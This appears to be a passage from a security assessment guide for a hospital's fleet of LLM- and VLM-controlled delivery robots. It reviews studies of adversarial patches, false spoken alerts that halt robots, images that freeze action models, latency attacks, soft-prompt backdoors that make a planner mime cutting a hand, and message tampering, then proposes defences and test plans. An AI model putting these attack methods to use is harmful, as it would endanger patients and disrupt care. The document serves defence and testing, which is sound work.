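In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide physical evidence using a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm. They optimised its surface to make tasks fail, pull the arm off its normal path and cause abrupt changes of direction. The method needed only the models' outputs, but it took about a week on a powerful graphics processor. They optimised the pattern using two VLAs, RDT and Pi0, and the same ball then worked against both.

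The table shows average task success. The simulated rows average the published results for 13 tasks, and the physical rows cover five tasks on a two-armed robot.

| Model and setting | Without the ball | With the ball |
|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulated clear table | 59.5% | 27.2% |
| RDT, simulated clutter and varied light | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| Pi0, simulated clear table | 76.7% | 36.8% |
| Pi0, simulated clutter and varied light | 35.7% | 1.8% |
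| RDT, physical robot | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Pi0, physical robot | 60.2% | 28.4% |

The headline drop of 31.2% to 39.9% in the simulation is in percentage points and doesn't show how the settings differed. The models kept nearly half of their successes on a clear table but lost almost all of them in clutter. A ward is closer to the cluttered setting, although the models already failed about two in three trials in clutter without the ball.

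On the physical robot, the drop was about 26 points for RDT and 32 for Pi0, roughly 81% and 82% of the drop on the same tasks in simulation. This is good evidence that an optimised pattern can still work when printed and seen under real lighting, but it is not direct evidence about AdvOF, which has a different target and must work as the robot drives around an object.

Yang and colleagues do not report a trial with a plain ball of the same size, so the ball itself may explain part of the effect. A ball with a pattern optimised only for abrupt changes of direction lowered success by 8 to 12 points. If a plain ball does no more harm than that, the full pattern still accounts for most of the drop.

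Extra cameras did not protect the VLAs. Success rates fell by 14 to 19 points when the ball appeared in one camera's view and by 31 to 40 points when it appeared in all three. The models combine the images before choosing a movement, so a disturbance does more harm when it appears in several images. Cameras provide an independent check only if separate software compares their images.

### Which protections have evidence behind them

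Islam and colleagues propose detecting altered photographs by adding a little random noise to an image and measuring how much its feature vector changes. They found that altered photographs are much more sensitive to this noise than normal ones, probably because their attack relies on a precise arrangement of tiny changes, which the noise disturbs.

The detector is weaker against attacks designed to withstand disturbance. AdvOF optimises an object over many views, and it largely withstood added noise, although noise was one of the changes that weakened it most. Li and Jiang argue that AdvNav's smooth pattern also resists common clean-up steps such as noise removal. A supplier who offers this detector should show results for all three kinds of attack.

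False alarms could also make the detector unusable during driving. If each of the 20 robots checks one image a second for 16 hours a day, the fleet checks 1,152,000 images a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,152 alarms, while the hospital's sheet allows 20 needless stops. The detector makes more sense when the robot adds something new to the map, because it has far fewer images to check and a person can review suspicious ones without stopping the robot.

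Hashes are a simpler way to protect stored photographs. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When staff approve the map, the software can calculate a hash of each photograph and store it where the robot's server cannot alter it. The software can later recalculate the hashes and compare them with the stored ones to detect alterations, even those people cannot see. This check cannot detect an adversarial object that was already in a photograph when staff approved it.

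Xu and colleagues protect the encoder itself by training it further. They generate patches during training and teach the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors with and without a patch. They also keep the vectors for clean images close to the original ones to limit the loss of normal performance. In simulation, this made OpenVLA more resistant to EDPA and to older patch attacks. The supplier has to do the training, and an attacker who obtains the new encoder can optimise a new patch against it. A buyer should therefore ask for results with patches created after the training finished.

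Promptfoo's *VLM Navigation Object Fusion*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue of vulnerabilities, recommends checking that an object keeps the same label from several positions, along with independent sensor checks, but reports no test of either. Comparing labels across views should catch a patch that works from only one side. It is a poor defence against AdvOF, which Xie and colleagues designed to produce the same false label from many views and tested from 20 new viewpoints per object.

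A second VLM is more promising if it differs enough from the first. AdvOF lost little effectiveness when transferred between related encoders but much more between different VLMs, so a larger version of the same model would add less protection than an unrelated one. Depth measurements can also help because AdvOF tries to preserve the object's shape, so a chair mislabeled as a fire extinguisher should fail a simple shape check. An attacker who knows about both checks could try to defeat them, but a successful attack would be harder to find.

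If the robot stops whenever it detects a disagreement, an attacker can halt the service just by making an object ambiguous. For a fixed destination, the robot can keep using the approved coordinates and leave the disputed label out of the map. It should ask a person only when it has no approved coordinates.

That person can catch an error that every model has missed, as long as the screen shows the goal on a floor plan. A message saying "Go to linen trolley?" would look correct even if the marker were on a chair in the wrong corridor. If staff spent ten seconds confirming each of the 600 daily trips in the example, they would lose 100 minutes a day and would probably soon stop looking carefully. Confirming only the 30 trips that rely on an object's appearance would take five minutes. The nurse could confirm the goal while making the request, before the three-second response time starts.

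For the hospital, the first priority is approved coordinates for rooms, followed by hashes for the stored map and human confirmation of important goals that the robot finds by appearance. None of these measures depends on recognising a particular attack. Detectors and more robust encoders are useful additions, but they have been tested mainly in simulations and against attacks their developers already knew.

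### A physical test with the right comparisons

Printing one pattern and driving past it once proves very little. The test has to vary at least five conditions.

| Condition | Illustrative levels | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | Straight ahead, 30° and 60° to the side | Some patches work only from the view their designer used |
| Distance | 1, 3 and 6 metres | A distant pattern covers few pixels, and a close one may extend beyond the image |
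| Light | Daylight, evening lamps, strong glare | Light can change the pattern and can also disrupt navigation without it |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, half hidden, briefly hidden by a passer-by | Partial views may weaken the pattern or make a normal object harder to recognise |
| Motion | Standing still, normal driving speed | Driving adds blur but also gives the robot more views |

These levels produce 162 combinations. As with notices, the tester also needs two baselines for each combination, one with an ordinary object of the same size and shape and one with no object, which brings the total to 486.

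Most of the combinations don't require a full trip. The tester can record images from the robot's own camera and run them through its VLM, then drive full trips for the combinations that produced the worst labels and for a random selection of the others, because a label that looks right in a single image can still change when the map combines several. A VLA may produce no labels, so the tester has to compare the robot's movements instead.

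The robot should use a copy of the hospital's map during these trials so that no false entries are left in the original. For each trip, the tester records the label, the cell the software chose, the robot's final position and the time until the robot was ready for another job. After removing the object, the tester repeats the request to see whether the false entry remains, and then sends a second robot that shares the map.

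## Testing whether the robot can be halted or slowed

A robot that recognises every object and obeys only authorised nurses can still fail to deliver medicine if an attacker makes it stop in a corridor. The attacker can do this in three ways, and each looks different in the robot's log.

| What happens | What the ward sees | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides to stop | The robot halts, and may say why | A stop command, a call for help or repeated acknowledgements, all on time |
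| The model ceases to act | The robot stands silently, as if on standby | Empty or "do nothing" outputs, all on time |
| The answer comes too late | The robot waits, then perhaps continues normally | A long gap, or an unusually long output |

A monitor that measures only response time will detect late answers but miss the other two problems.

### False alerts that the model believes

*Semantic denial of service* means halting a robot with messages that its model mistakes for real safety alerts. A hospital visitor might hide a loudspeaker that plays a short warning as the robot passes. Speech recognition turns the warning into text, and the planner orders a stop, which would be the right decision if a nurse had shouted the same words.

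*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether a simulated household robot could be halted or slowed. At each decision point, a VLM received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It then chose one of about 25 actions, such as driving somewhere, stopping or calling a person. The attacker could only add very short alerts to the transcript. The team used 15 alerts, some ordering the robot to stop and others reporting a hazard.

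The study tested four VLMs with seven versions of the standing instructions. It calls all seven defences, but one is a baseline that lets the model trust the audio it receives. The study also compared three ways of routing audio, and the table shows how often the robot came to a hard stop with each.

| Model | Operator and bystanders in one audio stream | Audio with speaker labels | Operator by text, bystanders by audio |
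|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

These rates are low because they average over all 15 alerts and all seven sets of instructions, including weak alerts and strong defences. The false alert arrived as an audio transcript in all three arrangements, and only the operator's channel changed. The results therefore support giving staff a separate channel better than they support Steinberg and Gal's conclusion that models give audio more authority than text. Although speaker labels marked the attacker as unknown, InternVL was the only model they clearly helped.

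Chinese orders were especially effective against Qwen, while Gemini and GPT-5-Nano responded more to English ones. A hospital should therefore test alerts in every language that people speak on its wards.

### Why two different alerts work better than one repeated

Steinberg and Gal then gave the models several alerts at a single decision point, using the six most effective ones.

| Alerts | Gemini | InternVL | Qwen | GPT-5-Nano |
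|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 35.8% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Two different ones | 77.5% | 65.8% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 29.2% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

The 98.3% rate is the highest in this comparison, although some individual orders to stop had rates of up to 100% against Gemini and Qwen under the baseline instructions. Steinberg and Gal's introduction attributes the 98.3% to multi-turn conversations, but it comes from three different alerts at one decision point. The highest rate in the separate test of four-turn conversations was 87.0%, with Qwen.

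The models may treat different alerts as corroboration. A repeated warning adds no information, whereas an order to stop followed by a hazard report would look like two independent signs of the same emergency. Safety engineers also give more weight to independent signals, but a model reading a transcript cannot tell that both alerts came from one loudspeaker.

There is a simpler possibility. If each alert has its own independent chance $p$ of stopping the robot, then at least one of two succeeds with probability

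$$1-(1-p)^2.$$

Applying this to the single-alert rates in the table gives an average of 83.4% across the four models. The measured average for two different alerts is 82.5%, so corroboration between the alerts is not needed to explain these results.

Another comparison gives more support to their explanation. Across a wider set of trials, a hazard report alone stopped the robot 5.2% of the time, and an order to stop alone did so 19.5% of the time. If the alerts in a pair acted independently, a hazard report and an order together would stop the robot 24% of the time, and two different orders would do so 35% of the time. Steinberg and Gal measured 31.3% for the mixed pair, which is higher than expected, and 28.0% for the two orders, which is lower. Corroboration would produce this pattern, provided that the single-alert trials were comparable to the paired ones.

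The models' explanations are weaker evidence because, as in the test with printed notes, the models wrote them after choosing. The explanation mentioned at least two kinds of signal in 63.0% of stops after varied alerts, compared with 46.1% of stops after repeated alerts.

### Counting robots that stall without stopping

A robot can lose time without a hard stop, for example by calling a nurse to a hazard that doesn't exist or by repeatedly acknowledging warnings instead of driving on. Steinberg and Gal therefore report a *disruption success rate* (DSR), the share of trials in which the model chooses a hard stop, a false alert to a person or a waiting response.

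The next table covers the five most effective alerts. The middle columns average over the four models.

| Instruction to the model | Hard stops | Disruption | Disruption with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust audio (the baseline) | 67.6% | 72.1% | 96% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Compare the alert with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% | 86% |
| Don't stop on audio alone; continue cautiously and alert the operator | 24.2% | 53.0% | 100% |
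| Work through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% | 100% |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% | 98% |
| Wait for three consistent alerts within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% | 87% |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that these instructions change the form of the disruption but do not prevent it. This describes Qwen well, but the other models less so. When told to ignore audio, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials but acknowledged the alert in another 88%. The same instruction reduced Gemini's DSR from 77.0% to 5.0% and GPT-5-Nano's from 70.4% to 26.7%.

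Qwen's figures are also hard to interpret because it often chose these responses when there was no attack. The useful quantity is the difference

$$\text{DSR}_{\text{net}} = \text{DSR}_{\text{attack}} - \text{DSR}_{\text{control}},$$

where the control trials contain no false alert. Under the instruction to ignore audio, Qwen's net DSR was 31.5 percentage points. Its control rate must therefore have been 66.5%, so about two thirds of its responses counted as disruption before anyone attacked it. Elsewhere, Steinberg and Gal give ranges of 5–25% and 9.8–59.8% for Qwen's control rates. These do not agree with each other or with 66.5%, so it is unclear how much disruption the attack added.

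DSR can also count an appropriate response as a failure. One of the instructions tells the model to alert the operator when it is told of a hazard it can't see, but DSR counts that alert as a disruption. A single acknowledgement may delay the robot by only a second or two, while a hard stop may last until someone arrives. A hospital test should therefore record how long the robot is delayed as well as DSR.

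### Why the model can't simply ignore warnings

The instruction to ignore audio reduced hard stops, but it also reduced the response to genuine hazards to below 7% in all four models. The reason is easy to see if a genuine warning and a false one produce the same transcript $x$ and the camera image $o$ is the same in both cases. The model then receives identical inputs, so

$$P(\text{stop} \mid x, o, \text{real hazard}) = P(\text{stop} \mid x, o, \text{false alert}).$$

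Any wording that lowers one side lowers the other by the same amount. The robot needs more information to tell the two cases apart, such as a sensor reading or the speaker's identity.

Camera images supply some of this information. Reports of hazards that a camera could check rarely caused hard stops, while claims of a fault inside the machinery caused them more often. Alerts can also disrupt the robot without causing a hard stop. When everyone's speech shared one audio stream, a report of another invisible hazard caused hard stops in 5.0% of trials but disruption in 59.0%, the highest DSR of any alert.

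Using a model with less safety training would not help. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen whose safety training other developers had removed. Its hard-stop rate was 14.5%, compared with 13.8% for the normal version, and 65–95% of its responses counted as disruption without any attack.

All these results concern decisions in a simulation. No robot moved, and most tests ended after one decision. The team put the alerts directly into the transcript, so the tests did not show whether a speech recogniser would correctly transcribe alerts played over a loudspeaker in a noisy ward. The study gives good evidence that short alerts can change what these models choose, but it does not measure how long a robot would stand still in a corridor.

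### Images that make a model do nothing

A vision-language-action model can also freeze when there is no warning for it to react to. It produces movements as a series of coded outputs, including one that ends the series or means "do nothing". In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for small image changes that make this output likely whatever the user has asked for.

Their method alternates between two searches. One replaces words in a set of instructions with synonyms, looking for the versions that are hardest to freeze. The other changes the image so that it freezes the model even with those instructions. In simplified form, it solves

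$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_{p_1,\ldots,p_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(F(x',p_i),\text{freeze}\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $p_i$ an instruction and $F$ the model. The loss $L$ is small when the model is likely to freeze. The limit $\epsilon$ was 4/255, so no colour value could change by more than about 1.6% of its range.

The tests used four sets of tasks from the LIBERO simulator. The table gives the share of altered images that froze each model.

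| Model | Random noise | Image tuned to one instruction | Image tuned to 20 varied instructions | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Pi0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

FreezeVLA's average attack success rate is 76.2%. Using 20 varied instructions instead of one produced most of the improvement, and searching for difficult synonyms added 2 to 11 percentage points. An attacker therefore doesn't need to predict what a nurse will tell the robot. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so testing with a dirty lens would not reveal this weakness.

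A frozen robot can also stay frozen because its camera view does not change, so the altered image can keep working. If an attack makes the robot move wrongly, the view changes and the image may stop working. A frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task. Two of the three models freeze by signalling that a series of movements is complete, so badly designed software could record a successful delivery.

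The attacker in FreezeVLA had full knowledge of the model and changed its camera images directly. An attacker may have that knowledge if a hospital uses a published model unchanged, but would still need access to the images. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test a physical robot or a printed pattern. FreezeVLA is a good reason to monitor a delivery robot's progress, but it does not estimate what a visitor could do.

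### Answers that arrive too late

A *latency attack* increases the time or computation that a model needs to answer. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take longer. A planner that writes 50 tokens a second takes 1.2 seconds to write its usual 60 tokens. If an attacker makes it write 2,000, it takes 40 seconds, even if the final plan is correct.

Attacks that halt or slow a system are a recognised category. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide based on work by Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists energy-latency attacks among eleven major types. But very little evidence comes from robots. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, identifies only one study on an embodied platform that meets its definition.

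FreezeVLA and semantic denial of service are not counted as latency attacks because neither has been shown to increase computation or response time. A model that outputs "do nothing" may answer as fast as usual. The distinction matters because a time limit or a cap on output length can contain a latency attack but can't help when the model promptly outputs a command to stop.

*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor planted in two VLMs that answer questions about driving scenes. The researchers added faint reflections to 10% of the training images and put long, irrelevant text before the correct answers. After training, a similar reflection in an image could make the model write text of this kind before answering.

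In one example, the average answer grew by about 30%, from 176.7 to 228.8 words, although the backdoor activated in only 28% of the trials. If the other answers kept their normal length, the affected ones grew by an average of about 186 words, more than doubling in length. The overall average therefore understates the delay when the backdoor activates.

Liu, Wang and colleagues counted the words in the model's answers but did not time the answers or drive a vehicle. Their study shows that an attacker can tamper with a model to make its answers longer, but not how many seconds this would delay a robot.

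### When a slower model makes the robot late

A slower model doesn't always cause a missed deadline, because the robot also spends time on other work. Gu and colleagues give a simple model for stages that run one after another. If a stage normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time $T$ and an attack makes it $A$ times slower, the robot misses a deadline $D$ when

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

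Suppose the hospital robot normally responds in 1.5 seconds, the LLM accounts for 80% of that time, and the limit is 3 seconds. The robot misses its limit if the LLM takes more than 2.25 times as long as usual. If the LLM accounted for only 20%, it could take up to six times as long and the robot would still meet the limit. The assessor should therefore ask how long each stage takes.

When many robots share a server, one slow request could in principle delay all of them. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that long answers alone cause little delay for other users. Modern servers add new requests to the running batch as soon as others finish, so a short request doesn't have to wait for a long one. Even when attackers sent 50–75% of the requests, other users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for the first part of their answer.

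The delay was much greater when the attackers exhausted the memory shared by requests. The abstract reports waits 75 to 742 times longer than normal, while the introduction reports an average slowdown of 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks. If a robot normally waits 0.2 seconds for an answer to begin, a 20-fold slowdown, the lowest of these figures, would make it wait 4 seconds. The tests did not involve robots, but a hospital that uses a shared cloud LLM similarly depends on memory shared by requests.

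Attackers can also overuse the server that some robots rely on for cases too difficult for their small onboard model. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack that makes the small model uncertain about ordinary images. The attack raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%, which multiplied the server's load by 2.16 without any extra requests from the attacker.

A simple queueing model shows why this can cause a much larger delay. With random arrivals and varying service times, the average time a request spends at the server is

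$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho},$$

where $s$ is the average time needed to process it and $\rho$ is the share of time the server is busy. If processing takes one second and the server is busy 40% of the time, a request takes 1.7 seconds on average. Multiplying the demand by 2.16 makes the server busy 86% of the time and raises the average to 7.4 seconds. In GateDrain's own simulations, the slowest 1% of other users' requests took 2.3 to 12.8 times longer.

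### What four stops a day cost

The hospital can convert these attacks into lost service without waiting for better studies. If each robot suffers $k$ stops a day, each stop lasts $r$ minutes and the robot is scheduled for $H$ minutes, its availability is

$$1-\frac{kr}{H}.$$

Suppose an attacker stops each robot four times a day and staff need six minutes to restart it each time. The 20 robots lose $20 \times 4 \times 6 = 480$ minutes a day, or 8 of their 320 robot-hours. Availability falls to 97.5% if nothing else fails, and the loss is two and a half times the hospital's daily allowance of 192 minutes.

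An attacker can cause these four stops even with a low success rate. If a false alert works 5% of the time, the attacker needs to play about 80 alerts where the robot can hear them, or one every 12 minutes during its 16-hour day. A robot that ignores 95% of false alerts may therefore still miss its availability target. The tester should estimate how many attempts an attacker could make as well as how many succeed.

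Shorter stops reduce downtime as much as fewer stops do. If an automatic check lets each robot continue after ten seconds, the same 80 stops cause a little over 13 minutes of downtime across the fleet instead of eight hours. Availability stays above 99.9%, although the robots still exceed the target of one needless stop per robot per day.

### Keeping the stop function away from the model

The most useful change is a stop channel that does not pass through the LLM or VLM. An emergency button, the local collision sensors, and a simple recogniser that detects only a spoken stop command can each halt the wheels directly. The hospital can then keep bystanders' speech out of the planner's input while still letting them stop the robot in an emergency. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks and safety classifiers outside the LLM for this reason, but they did not test either.

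This change doesn't prevent false stops, because a visitor can still press the button or shout, but it lets staff test the stop function separately from the model and set a fixed rule for restarting. For example, the robot could continue after ten seconds if its path is clear and nobody has pressed the button. If someone has pressed it, a member of staff would have to restart the robot.

Sensors can also verify many alerts. If someone reports an overheating motor, ordinary software can read the motor's temperature, which Steinberg and Gal's models could not do. The robot should slow down or stop during the check. Asking the model to compare the alert with its camera image is less reliable. With InternVL, this instruction raised the rate of hard stops from 45% to 71%. Some real hazards, such as a spill around the corner, will be outside the sensors' view. The robot can then take another route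 or ask for help, which is faster than waiting for a restart.

Checking a speaker's identity is more useful for deciding who may restart the robot or change its task than who may stop it, because the robot should stop even for a stranger who sees a child behind it. A model can't recognise a voice from a transcript, which may be why hard stops still occurred in 57.8% of trials when the model was instructed to act only on registered voices. The speech system has to check the voice, and ordinary software has to enforce the result. A recording of a nurse might pass a weak voice check, so a badge is safer for important permissions.

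### Limiting time, output and server load

The response deadline stops the robot from acting on a late plan, but an attacker who forces the robot into fallback mode has still interrupted the service. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a chain of models in which the protections either left processing very slow or discarded 96.7% of the data. Automatic retries can add to the load by sending the same compute-heavy request again, so the software should limit them too.

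Response deadlines do not detect a model that answers on time but keeps the robot idle. The robot also needs a progress timer, which raises an alarm if the robot has an active task but has neither moved closer to its goal nor recorded a valid reason to wait, such as a closed lift. An unexplained "do nothing" does not count as a valid reason. The software should also check the robot's position before it accepts that a task is complete.

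Output limits work only if the server enforces them. Asking a model to be brief may shorten its normal answers, but the model can ignore the request. Gu and colleagues report that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had output limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above what they normally needed. A hospital should base its limit on the lengths of real plans. If nearly all of them fit in 120 tokens, a limit of 150 at 50 tokens a second would cap writing time at 3 seconds. The limit must also count any hidden reasoning the model writes before its answer.

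A robot that plans in steps needs a limit for the whole errand as well as for each answer. Nineteen answers of 3 seconds each add 57 seconds to a delivery, even though each answer stays within its limit. If the model reaches either limit partway through a plan, the robot should reject the plan, because the missing part may contain the instruction to wait for a person or lock the drawer.

Reserved server capacity can protect the fleet when other users overload the server. In one simulated test, Gu and colleagues combined reserved capacity and priority for authenticated users with limits on everyone else. During a flood of requests, adding a combined limit on all untrusted requests cut the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also increased the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests that the server rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

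This trade-off suits a hospital fairly well because it knows all 20 robots and can authenticate each one. Every robot should still have its own limit, or one compromised robot could use the whole reserve. The hospital also needs to ask whether its cloud provider reserves memory as well as processing time, since shared memory caused the longest delays in the study by Wang, Fan and colleagues.

The separate stop channel and automatic restart should come first, because anyone on the ward can make a noise and a long restart keeps the robot out of service after each false alarm. Deadlines, progress timers and output limits are easy to add. Reserved capacity matters most if the robots share a server with people outside the hospital. These measures have not been tested together on a fleet of service robots, and Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain a latency attack across a whole system.

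### Measuring it on the ward

Testers can start with recorded transcripts to find which alerts change the planner's decisions, then play those alerts through a loudspeaker in an empty corridor. They should test single, repeated and varied alerts at different distances and levels of background noise. Trials with ordinary conversation and trials with no added sound provide the baselines.

Each series also needs staged hazards, some of them outside the camera's view. The tester should mix these with false alerts so that the robot's operators don't know which to expect. For every trial, the tester records the action the model chose, the time until the wheels stopped, the time until the task resumed and whether anyone had to help.

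To test for freezing, engineers can replace the model's output with valid "do nothing" messages and time how long the robot takes to raise an alarm. This tests the monitor without requiring a working attack. They can test deadlines by delaying answers by 1, 5 and 30 seconds. They can test output limits by replacing the planner with a program that never stops producing output.

Load tests should run on a copy of the server, and if that copy is hosted in the cloud, the tester needs the provider's permission. The tester sends normal requests for all 20 robots, gradually adds other traffic and records the slowest 1% of responses for each robot. The test should continue after the extra traffic stops, because a queue that takes ten minutes to clear will keep delaying the robots after an attack ends.

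## Checking models, middleware and cloud links

Outside developers write most of the software that a hospital's robots run. One company may train the planner and another may host it, while others write the *middleware*, which carries messages between the robot's components. An attacker who changes one of these parts before delivery, or alters its messages later, can attack the robot without feeding false input to its cameras or microphones.

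### A planner that passes its acceptance tests

A backdoored planner learns from two sets of examples. One pairs ordinary requests with correct plans, and the other pairs requests containing a trigger with the attacker's plan. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x),\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x \oplus \tau),\,y_{\text{bad}})\big],$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ its correct plan, $\tau$ the trigger and $y_{\text{bad}}$ the attacker's plan. $F$ is the model, and the loss $L$ grows as its output departs from the plan in the example. The first part is ordinary training, so the robot keeps working normally.

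Acceptance tests measure only how a backdoored model behaves without its trigger. If the trigger is an invented word that no nurse would use, a robot could complete a million deliveries without exposing the backdoor. Searching for the word is also impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token triggers, and trying them all at ten per second would take more than three years.

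*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University paper accepted for the IROS 2026 robotics conference, shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only a small part of the system. Several robots share an unmodified LLM on a server, and each adds its own *soft prompt*, a short series of numerical vectors trained to adapt the general model to a particular job. The backdoor is entirely in the soft prompt, which contains a few hundred thousand numbers, while some of the LLMs contain seven or eight billion. A check of the LLM's files would therefore not detect it.

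The attacker either supplies the training examples or has access to the tuning process, but can't change the shared LLM or the robot's hardware. After delivery, the attacker only has to get a trigger word into a request. In the hospital, the attacker could be a contractor who adapts the planner to the wards and has an accomplice who can speak to the robot. The method also needs the LLM's weights to find good triggers, so the team tested only models whose weights are public.

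They trained on 5,000 household tasks from VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic activities. They first used software to search for two-token trigger words that were likely to produce the malicious plan. They then added each trigger to 10% of the examples, with the malicious plan as the answer, and trained the soft prompt on these and the normal examples.

The attack success rate was 97.3% to 100% with two triggers in each of seven LLMs. This score gives partial credit, so a plan with only the first two of the three malicious steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut a hand) would score 67%. Even so, a score of 97.3% means at least 92% of the plans included the injury.

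Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of the output was free of harmful steps. This measure, called "clean data accuracy" in the paper, doesn't show that the plans worked. To test that, the team ran plans for six tasks in the simulator with five of the models. The average success rate was slightly higher after the attack for all five. With Llama-2, for example, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%.

Results on individual tasks changed much more. Llama-2's success fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. Al Nahian and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A hospital with an earlier version it trusts should still compare the two versions task by task, since an average can hide changes this large.

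The team also ran the planner on a physical robot, an arm mounted on a Segway base with a camera overhead. They asked it to serve an apple, in a request that contained a trigger. The robot put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting movement on a toy hand. One demonstration can't establish a success rate, but it shows that every step was a valid skill and that nothing after the planner rejected the plan. A bystander would have had little warning, because reaching for a knife is reasonable when someone has asked for an apple.

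### What might reveal a backdoor

Some backdoors respond to words that the attacker never chose. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained one model with 10 or 20 triggers selected by older methods, unrelated words activated the backdoor in 71.6% and 40.3% of tests, respectively. Their method reduced these rates to 2.5% and 1.6%.

The paper presents the lower rates as evidence of stealth, but a tester could also use them to look for a backdoor. At a rate of 1.6%, adding random invented words to 300 requests would activate the backdoor at least once with a probability of about 99%, if the trials were independent and the words were in the right position. The paper gives no such rate for the models with two triggers, which may respond less often to other words. The test is still worth running because it takes only 300 requests, but a negative result would be weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

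Existing scanners look for an unusually strong link between particular words and one fixed output, or try to reconstruct the trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using many triggers weakens that signal. But they tested no defences, so their paper doesn't show whether a scanner would find this backdoor.

Checking the robot's plan doesn't require finding the trigger. If ordinary software has stored the nurse's destination, as recommended earlier for notices and labels, the check will reject a plan that a trigger has changed from room 12 to room 21, just as it would reject one changed by a false sign. A trigger that makes the robot wait in a corridor would pass this check, but the progress timer should catch it.

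Al Nahian and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training, so continuing to train the infected soft prompt may not remove it. Discarding that soft prompt and training a new one on trusted examples should remove the backdoor, because the shared LLM is clean.

Replacing a small file is not enough when the backdoor is in the main model. BALD, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, fine-tunes the LLM, though its developers tested it on virtual agents. TrojanRobot, released in 2024, puts the backdoor in a VLM and has been demonstrated on a physical robot. The hospital therefore has to ask about the vision model, the planner and any small files that adapt either one.

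### Messages altered between the robot and its model

A model that has not been tampered with offers little protection if someone alters the messages it sends or receives. In a *man-in-the-middle attack*, the attacker sits between two computers and reads or alters what they send each other. Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, tested this attack on a commercial robot vacuum cleaner. They had added a small computer that ran object-detection software and exchanged structured text messages with ChatGPT.

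The researchers began with a command-line simulation, moved to a tabletop set-up and then used a physical robot vacuum. Their gray-box attacker could intercept, insert and change messages. They tested four attack scenarios with three versions of ChatGPT. Two scenarios used prompt injection and two changed the model's output. They report that a remote attacker could bypass safety rules, override motor commands and give the user false feedback.

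Which protections can help depends on whether an attacker alters the messages sent to the model or the model's replies. If the attacker deletes an obstacle from the list of detected objects before it reaches the model, the model plans a route through the space where the obstacle is. The attacker can also replace the model's answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly orders a vacuum cleaner to stop, while the motors receive a command to continue. Making the model better at refusing bad requests can't prevent this, because the model has already given the right answer.

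Local collision avoidance limits the damage from an obstacle being deleted from a message if it reads the distance sensors directly. The robot may still choose a blocked corridor and have to turn back, but it shouldn't hit a trolley that is missing from the message. The assessor can compare the robot's log of sent messages with the server's log of received ones to find out where information disappeared.

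The vacuum study shows what an attacker can do from this position, but it doesn't show how easy it is to get there. Web connections normally use *TLS*, which encrypts messages and detects changes to them. TLS also lets the robot check the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity. Software that skips this check may set up an encrypted connection to the attacker instead of the real server.

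### What ROS 2 security covers

By default, ROS 2 doesn't authenticate message senders, so a program on the same network can publish false distance readings. False readings are more dangerous than an altered message to the LLM, because the braking software may also use them.

*RIPA* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on LLM-controlled robots in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The middleware attack falsifies LiDAR data and requires an unsecured ROS 2 configuration. According to the paper, enabling authentication and encryption in SROS2, a set of ROS 2 security tools, stops the attack.

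With these protections on, each component has a certificate and a private key. It has to prove its identity before it can exchange messages with other components, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading those messages. A permissions file can also limit the topics that each component may use. For example, it could let the camera software publish images but not wheel commands.

Like the timing settings, these protections don't check message content, so a backdoored planner with valid keys can still send the robot to the wrong room.

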